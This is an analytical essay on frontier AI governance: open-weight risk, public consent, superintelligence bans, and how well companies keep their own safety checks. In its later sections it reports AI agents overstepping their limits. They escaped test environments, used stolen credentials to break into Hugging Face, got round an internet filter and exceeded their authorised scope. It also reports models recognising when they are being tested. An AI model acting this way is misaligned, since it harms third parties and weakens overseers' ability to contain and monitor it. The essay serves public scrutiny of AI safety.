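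Later researchers and companies have taken up the idea more readily than the full procedure. In their safety frameworks, OpenAI and Meta both consider what rival tools allow. But in November 2026 Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with such baselines. They cite one that came closer, in which researchers adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. The 2024 result on software flaws is now out of date, because it assumed a stable balance between attack and defence, and OpenAI has since rated one of its models Critical for cyber capability. Someone would have to repeat the test with current open models to learn whether the marginal risk is still low.

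The test cannot settle whether to release a model, as its inventors acknowledged, because it does not compare benefits with risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Small increases can also add up. If each of ten releases raised the expected number of serious attacks by 5 per cent, each might look acceptable compared with the last, but the total would rise by about 63 per cent. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to also review the cumulative trend periodically.

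### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Releasing a model and correcting mistakes as they appear works poorly when the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe, because nobody can recall published weights or undo an epidemic.

The risk can also grow after release. Toner acknowledges that someone might invent a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Their safety training would offer little protection, since users can undo it with a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues report that even advanced methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most attackers would not need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team could remove the safeguards and publish the result.

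Supporters of open release reply that closed developers cannot recall a capability either, because thieves may copy the weights and rivals learn to build equivalent models. Kapoor and Narayanan think that adversaries, especially states, can match the frontier within months. They accept that restrictions may help in the short run. But they expect that a government trying to maintain them would need ever wider powers over open models, paid access to closed models and perhaps the movement of researchers, and it might not give those powers back.

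Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, a step they cannot reverse. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the open-weight framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners. It then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Another option is to remove hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, although a user can still supply the missing information. They also recommend stricter capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Z.AI has an interest in rules that permit its own releases, and Anthropic has warned about the dangers of models such as GLM-5.3.

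These replies are more convincing for cyberattacks than for epidemics. A hospital can repair its software and restore its records, and its security staff can use the same model as the attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing measures against bioterrorism will work equally well against attackers who use AI. That may be true of each attempt, but AI could also increase the number of attempts. If screening had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one got through would be about 40 per cent for ten attempts and 92 per cent for fifty.

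This view is harder to defend for superintelligence. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they identify because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a loss-of-control catastrophe speculative, but they accept that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop further releases, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

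## The view that the public must consent, even to building such systems at all

A published model might harm many people who would never have downloaded one. So might a model that a company keeps on its own servers, if someone steals it or it escapes the company's control. Some people conclude that anyone exposed to a grave risk must have a say in whether developers take it. Others go further, arguing that nobody should build the most powerful systems until scientists agree that doing so is safe and the public approves. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, since a public with a real say might choose to go ahead.

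### The argument from imposed risk

A doctor testing a new drug must get each volunteer's consent, however promising the drug is. But people cannot avoid the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic by declining to use ChatGPT. Developers therefore impose that risk on others, and they do so knowingly, since several of their leaders have warned of catastrophe. Upreti's *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance* describes the same imbalance, in which private firms have the technical knowledge while the public bears the risk.

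*Crossed Wires* (2026), a column in South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who objects that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris says that the heads of the top laboratories privately expect an 80 per cent chance of utopia and a 20 per cent chance of human extinction. This is his account of their views, not a published estimate. His objection would still hold if the risk were much lower, because even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

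The comparison with medicine is limited, because nobody asks every resident before a chemical plant opens, and a society in which each person could veto every risk would do very little. Most people who hold this view therefore mean collective consent, given through a law, a vote or a representative assembly that is free to say no. This is still a stronger requirement than a government veto, because a regulator could approve a model on technical advice without anyone asking the public how much risk it would accept.

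Austin proposes that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. These requirements respond to three faults in how the United States makes such decisions now: a few officials and executives have put their own wish for speed in place of what most people want, they meet in private, and voters have no say in what they agree to. The White House accord meets none of these requirements, since no legislature voted on it. Austin thinks the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning is no more democratic. A law that Congress debated in public would come much closer to meeting the requirements, so they do not necessarily call for a referendum.

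### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 per cent said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace was roughly right. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said the pace was too quick.

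*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The poll found that 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society, while 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. So some people think AI benefits them but harms others, and the consent argument rests on that distinction.

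Public support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how the question is worded. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which most wanted to slow development but very few wanted to stop it completely. The two findings are compatible if respondents took a pause to be temporary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, found in an October 2025 survey that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause "until safety is proven". Proof might take decades or never come, so some of those respondents may have endorsed a much longer halt than they had in mind.

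Polls also show clearer support for a check on companies than for a public vote. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) found that 80 per cent of 1,690 adults backed federal authority to block a risky system. Only 9 per cent thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to protect the public. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies highest, with technology companies fourth. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI.

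### What public input has changed

Several developers have asked the public for advice. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reviews these efforts. Landemore, who wrote it, is a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on one of its programmes. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. But a small internal team wrote it, with advice from outside experts and the model itself.

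In 2023 OpenAI's programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do. Meta went furthest in getting people to talk to one another. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality service, and two later forums on generative AI each drew more than 1,000. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the first of them. Yet the lab's associate director, Siu (2025), cited Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a small group often makes the rules in private.

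All these exercises concerned how a product should behave, not whether the company should build a more capable model, and none obliged the company to follow the answer. Critics call this "participation-washing", which Tech Policy Press applies to ethics boards and round tables that simulate inclusion. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, a scholarly article, argues that public contestability is crucial if companies are to serve the public interest, meaning that outsiders must be able to challenge a decision, not just comment beforehand.

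Governments have not done much better at consulting the public. A study of Australia, Colombia and the United States, published on George Washington University's research site DataGovHub, found that none of these governments made much effort to seek public views on AI, and that fewer than 1 per cent of their people took part. Low turnout matters a great deal in an open consultation, where people with the time or a financial interest are most likely to reply, but it need not matter if organisers choose participants by lot, as they do for a citizens' assembly.

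Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have had mixed results. Ireland's assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. France's climate convention sent the government 149 proposals, and ministers and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. The Irish assembly had more effect largely because a binding vote followed it.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

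In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and when there was "strong public buy-in". A public majority could therefore keep the ban in place but could not lift it against scientific opinion.

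The Statement does not specify how large a majority counts as strong, which countries' people it covers, or who would enforce the ban. Its brevity helped people with very different politics to sign. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that 64 per cent of respondents in the organisers' polling agreed with the Statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Nobody can tell in advance exactly which training run will produce a superintelligence, so an enforceable law would have to restrict something inspectors can measure, such as computing power.

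Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, propose such a law in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose an AI system's aims because they grow it through training instead of designing it. They believe a superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would use the world's resources for its own ends and kill everyone in the process, leaving no chance to try again.

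Their ban would apply worldwide. They suggest making it illegal to publish research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, or to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In a year of training, eight Nvidia H100 chips would perform about 10²³ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number used to train today's leading models. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored warnings, other countries would have to be ready to disable it by sabotage, cyberattack or, if necessary, an air strike.

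Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is much more specific than the Statement and depends much less on consent. If they are right that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, a vote in favour would not make building one any safer. Their plan also risks war, which only near-certainty about the danger could justify, whereas the Statement calls only for a halt while experts still disagree.

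#### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes a financial motive unlikely, although he still owns equity in OpenAI.

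Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He also thought models were becoming harder to monitor because they now recognise when someone is testing them. He thought people in the industry sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pressing on.

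In that interview he did not name a specific ban or a way to enforce one, so his resignation supports the claim that there is a race more than it supports any particular remedy. Sharma and Monalisa note in the Indian Express that current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his concern. They add that the public should not have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going wrong inside a company.

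### Whether people would accept the costs

Polls can mislead because respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a safeguard, so some surveys have included a trade-off. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found in June 2026 that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered.

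In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent after respondents considered that China might take the lead, but half still preferred limits. These results answer the objection fairly well for safety rules that slow development. They are weaker evidence for a ban, because none of the questions mentioned a painful consequence, such as a cancer treatment arriving ten years later. Supporters of citizens' assemblies would give participants time to weigh such consequences with expert help.

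### Whose consent counts

Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave most of the people at risk without a say. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that when the United Nations Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, nobody from civil society spoke, and nobody from the Global South spoke except as a member country's representative. The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity. This gives its governments little direct power over developers.

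One approach is to work through governments. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Landemore proposes asking people directly. AI companies would use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of users within months and draft a short statement of what AI should and should never do. Participants would then debate and revise it online. National assemblies, and eventually a global one, could amend or replace it.

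Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. People who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, and she cites an Economist investigation that found leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. The companies whose power is in dispute would also run the opening round. The result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break daily but which has gained influence over decades. If superintelligence is only a few years away, influence that grows this slowly would come too late to serve as consent.

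### A halt in one country

Amodei objects to a complete halt because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to a ban in the United States alone, but a weaker one to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The Statement does not limit its ban to one country either.

In Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, the answer rests on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but settles for a hare if they doubt the others. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each country, that racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and that slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the rival also slows down,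 then:

value of slowing down = 4p; value of racing = 3

A country should slow down if p is greater than three-quarters, so it needs good evidence about its rival more than it needs a world government with the power to coerce. Landemore and Tang think this evidence requires inspections and a witness both sides trust. Evaluators hired by the laboratories could not reassure Beijing, so Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and of national governments. An assembly could make inspectors' findings more credible, but it would still need inspectors who could get into Chinese and American data centres.

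The argument also depends on how much leaders value winning. If racing while the rival waits were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing even if it were certain the other would slow down. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the country in front, is worth less than a shared slowdown. Leaders who doubt the danger will not accept this, so agreement on the risk probably has to come before agreement on a halt.

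### The cost of waiting

A delay would also harm people who never agreed to it. If superintelligence could cure major diseases, some patients would die while the world waited, and they would have as much reason to complain as the victims of an accident. Suppose it would save a million lives a year and a ban delayed it by five years. Five million people would die who could have been saved. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the ban would save about as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.06 percentage points.

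Supporters of a ban think that waiting would reduce the risk by far more than that. They also think it is morally worse to endanger people without their permission than to fail to provide a cure, just as a doctor may not experiment on an unwilling patient to save five others. A ban would also preserve many of AI's benefits. The Future of Life Institute argues that AI tools short of superintelligence could help solve humanity's most pressing problems, although the much lower computing limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would also block the training of many new tools. The calculation favours waiting only if researchers use the time to make the technology safer and the ban does not just move the work to less careful developers.

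## Do a company's own checks hold when they are costly?

No binding agreement yet requires every developer to hold back a dangerous model, so whether hostile states or groups get one still depends largely on each company's own checks. These include its safety framework, directors who can overrule the chief executive, and employees who object when something looks wrong. A company gives up little by respecting these checks while its models pass their tests. The checks matter when holding back a model would mean losing revenue or a lead over rivals.

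### Why a company may accept too much risk

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model, and the release carries a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, perhaps because a terrorist group uses the model to start an epidemic. The expected harm to the public is:

0.005 × $5 trillion = $25 billion

If the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners cannot lose more than that, even if a court makes it pay out everything it has. Their expected loss is only:

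0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

On average, the company gains $5 billion from the release. Society as a whole, including the company, loses $15 billion on average, unless the model's users gain enough to offset this. The company gains on average whenever the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $1 trillion is the $10 billion it would earn. For society, the break-even point is 0.2 per cent. If the risk is between those two figures, the release is profitable for the company but harmful overall.

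A $1 trillion valuation is realistic. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

In practice a company might expect to lose much less than $5 billion, because victims of an epidemic would have to trace it to a particular model and persuade a court that the developer was at fault as well as the attacker. But executives could die in the same epidemic, and some take such dangers very seriously. Wiblin notes that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

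If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that waits loses the $10 billion to the rival, and the public still faces roughly the same $25 billion in expected harm. Even a company that cared about strangers as much as about its shareholders would achieve little by waiting alone. Competition can also raise the risk by rushing testing. If the chance of disaster increases to 0.8 per cent, the expected harm becomes $40 billion, but the company's expected loss rises only to $8 billion, which is still less than the $10 billion it would earn.

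Amodei accepts the general point in his November essay, which thezvi quotes: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Checks that gave way

#### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's directors used their strongest power on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* collects later reporting, which suggests that they believed he had misled them. He allegedly led one director to think that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner off the board. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, reportedly listed 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives.

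Nobody disputed the OpenAI board's legal right to dismiss Altman, but he was back within days. Ninety-five per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and the colleagues who followed him, so the staff could credibly threaten to leave. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any employees while its largest investor built a competitor. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board.

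Altman's dismissal is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Staff might have behaved differently if the board had shown them evidence of a serious danger. Still, the directors could not enforce a decision that employees and investors both refused to accept.

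Many of the people most likely to support a future safety objection then left OpenAI. By May 2024 eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had gone, including both leaders of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team that month and moved its work into other research groups.

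#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause applied when a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and its protections were not ready, which is when stopping would cost the company most. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. But it already had competitors when it made the promise. By 2026 it had much more revenue to lose, and its models were closer to the levels at which it might have had to stop.

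*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) had already made the case for changing such promises. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases so it can find and fix the faults. He thinks proper research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should start with rough rules and keep improving them. He advises critics to pay less attention to gaps in the reasoning and more to how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the questions they left open.

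That is a good defence of correcting a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a weaker one of dropping a promise that was meant to hold when the company would rather not keep it. Outsiders have trouble telling whether the company has learned something or just decided the promise is too burdensome, especially when nobody else has to approve the change.

Outsiders can examine the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced with the new policy. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its broad questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought that Anthropic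 had overlooked a possible acceleration in AI research. The old promise would have required Anthropic to pause if its protections were inadequate, but an unfavourable review of a Risk Report does not require it to do anything comparable.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often see a problem before anyone outside the company can. In an interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on the technical work that makes AI systems safe. That influence depends on whether staff can object and speak to outside investigators without losing their jobs.

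In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of how the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real cause was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

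Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that kind of monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation of leaking. He denied leaking. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers' 8 October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies described how he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

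OpenAI's research leaders replied the following day in a statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors.

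Wiblin thought OpenAI's reasons for firing the researchers looked like pretexts, partly because it gave each of them a different reason in simultaneous meetings. He added that later Wall Street Journal reporting suggested the firings began with a leak investigation. OpenAI's account could be true, since someone can raise a legitimate concern and also mishandle a document. But the company has published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. Its remaining staff also do not know how much they can safely tell an investigator.

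Outsiders had the same difficulty with earlier dismissals. In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. These cases do not establish that OpenAI punishes dissent, because an employee's departure proves little to the public without an independent finding.

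#### Promises and silence at Google DeepMind

Wiblin also criticised Google DeepMind that autumn, when the company was in a dispute with its British staff over contracts that bar them from ever criticising Google. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, drew attention to the clause in a BBC interview on 21 October. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a former senior researcher, published the wording he had signed in 2024. He wrote that the clause made no exception for whistleblowing and that nothing had changed after he formally complained about it in September.

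British law voids any contract term that prevents an employee from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. But a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe may not know in advance whether the law would cover a warning. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* thought an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google also removed the lifetime ban from new employees' contracts but left existing contracts unchanged.

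Google has also abandoned a public promise about misuse of its technology by governments. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) recalls that DeepMind pledged in 2018 to take no part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and in 2026 it signed a deal with the Pentagon. Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had written a 25-page alternative with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. The senior staff never replied, and Turner learned of the deal from a Signal group. This is one participant's account of the internal dispute, but anyone can compare the old and new principles.

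Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose independence and access to the people building the models.

### When companies held back

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, like Google, allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused because the terms would not have ruled out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. According to Turner, the label damaged Anthropic's sales to other businesses. The refusal is unusually good evidence of restraint because it cost Anthropic money and the government imposed the penalty publicly, so outsiders did not have to rely on the company's word.

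Most restraint in 2026 took the form of delays, which are harder to assess because a company can usually recover some of the lost time and outsiders rarely know its original plans.

#### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face to find information that would help with their task. About 700 of them took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

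OpenAI then put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run started, so the pause did not delay its next flagship model for long.

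On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a filter that restricted its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. In either account, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong.

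At the end of September the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. Giving up a planned launch is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing training for two weeks. But customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, and OpenAI might have to pay for the damage, so the decision was also largely in its commercial interest.

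#### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems during testing. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* counts four cases the company has disclosed. In August 2026, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic announced its largest delay on 30 November, without a specific incident having preceded it. Amodei said the company had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the delay would last at least six weeks, and he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

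Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights against theft and improve its models' alignment. It had moved dozens of specialists to security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* in the Russian magazine Profile. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei added in a note to the essay that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

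Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of the announcement, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will be able to see when pretraining starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where it warned investors that the delay could affect revenue. This disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic still decides by itself when the safety work is good enough.

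Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, but the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The company had already released its new models for the current quarter, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so the delay affects revenue mainly in 2027.

Anthropic may have lost more through some earlier decisions. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November it was also withholding some newer models from general release until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

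Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule is a voluntary, shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. It covers research meant to make later models more capable, but not work on alignment, security and safety. Researchers could use that exemption to avoid the wait for capability research, even unintentionally, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps with safety but also makes the model more capable. An evaluator with the full access that Anthropic has promised, but not yet granted, might notice this.

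As far as outsiders know, the companies' own leaders made every decision in the table, without orders from any government or independent body.

| Decision | Trigger | Cost to the company | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks of some training and a later start for its largest run | The break-in, which METR investigated; not the pause itself |
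| OpenAI's September pause | An agent that got round internet restrictions; by another account, probes of government sites | "A real competitive cost", with no published figure | Some of the incidents; not how much work stopped |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | A planned October launch | Whether the model appeared on schedule; not the tests |
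| Anthropic's training delay | No specific incident; weight security and alignment | At least six weeks, partly offset by smaller-scale work | An earlier mention in the prospectus; not the original date |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | The prospect of AI improving itself | Two weeks without the newest model for some research | Very little without an evaluator inside the company |

### What independent reviewers found

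#### The AI Now Institute's comparison

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque asked whether a developer's legal structure affects how it behaves. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. It appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

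Lévesque compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent, Alphabet, which claims a similar public mission but is an ordinary for-profit corporation. If legal form made a large difference, OpenAI and Anthropic should put their missions ahead of profit more often than Alphabet does. Lévesque describes each structure, assesses the companies' practices and considers how outsiders could enforce the missions.

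She concludes that all three ultimately resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. She attributes this mainly to the rising cost of training and running models, which makes every developer dependent on investors. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The comparison is useful because it goes beyond the companies' promises. But three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from other influences, particularly as they compete for the same investors and researchers. Charters, financial filings and press reports also tend to cover released products, so an outsider relying on them may never learn about a model that executives quietly held back. The conclusion that the companies resolve every tension in favour of money is too strong, given that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's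 terms. It fits OpenAI's and Google's retreats from earlier promises better.

#### METR's reviews from inside

METR can observe more than researchers who rely on public records, because developers give it access to internal information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. The companies could redact confidential material, but METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted material was important to its conclusions.

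METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. A developer unhappy with a review could therefore make the next one much harder.

Anthropic gave METR deeper access for a second study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Researchers examined data on training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed matters because the company's tests and safeguards have to keep up with the models.

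METR found that Anthropic's scores on a set of standard tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

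Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate in informal Slack polls, reporting that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

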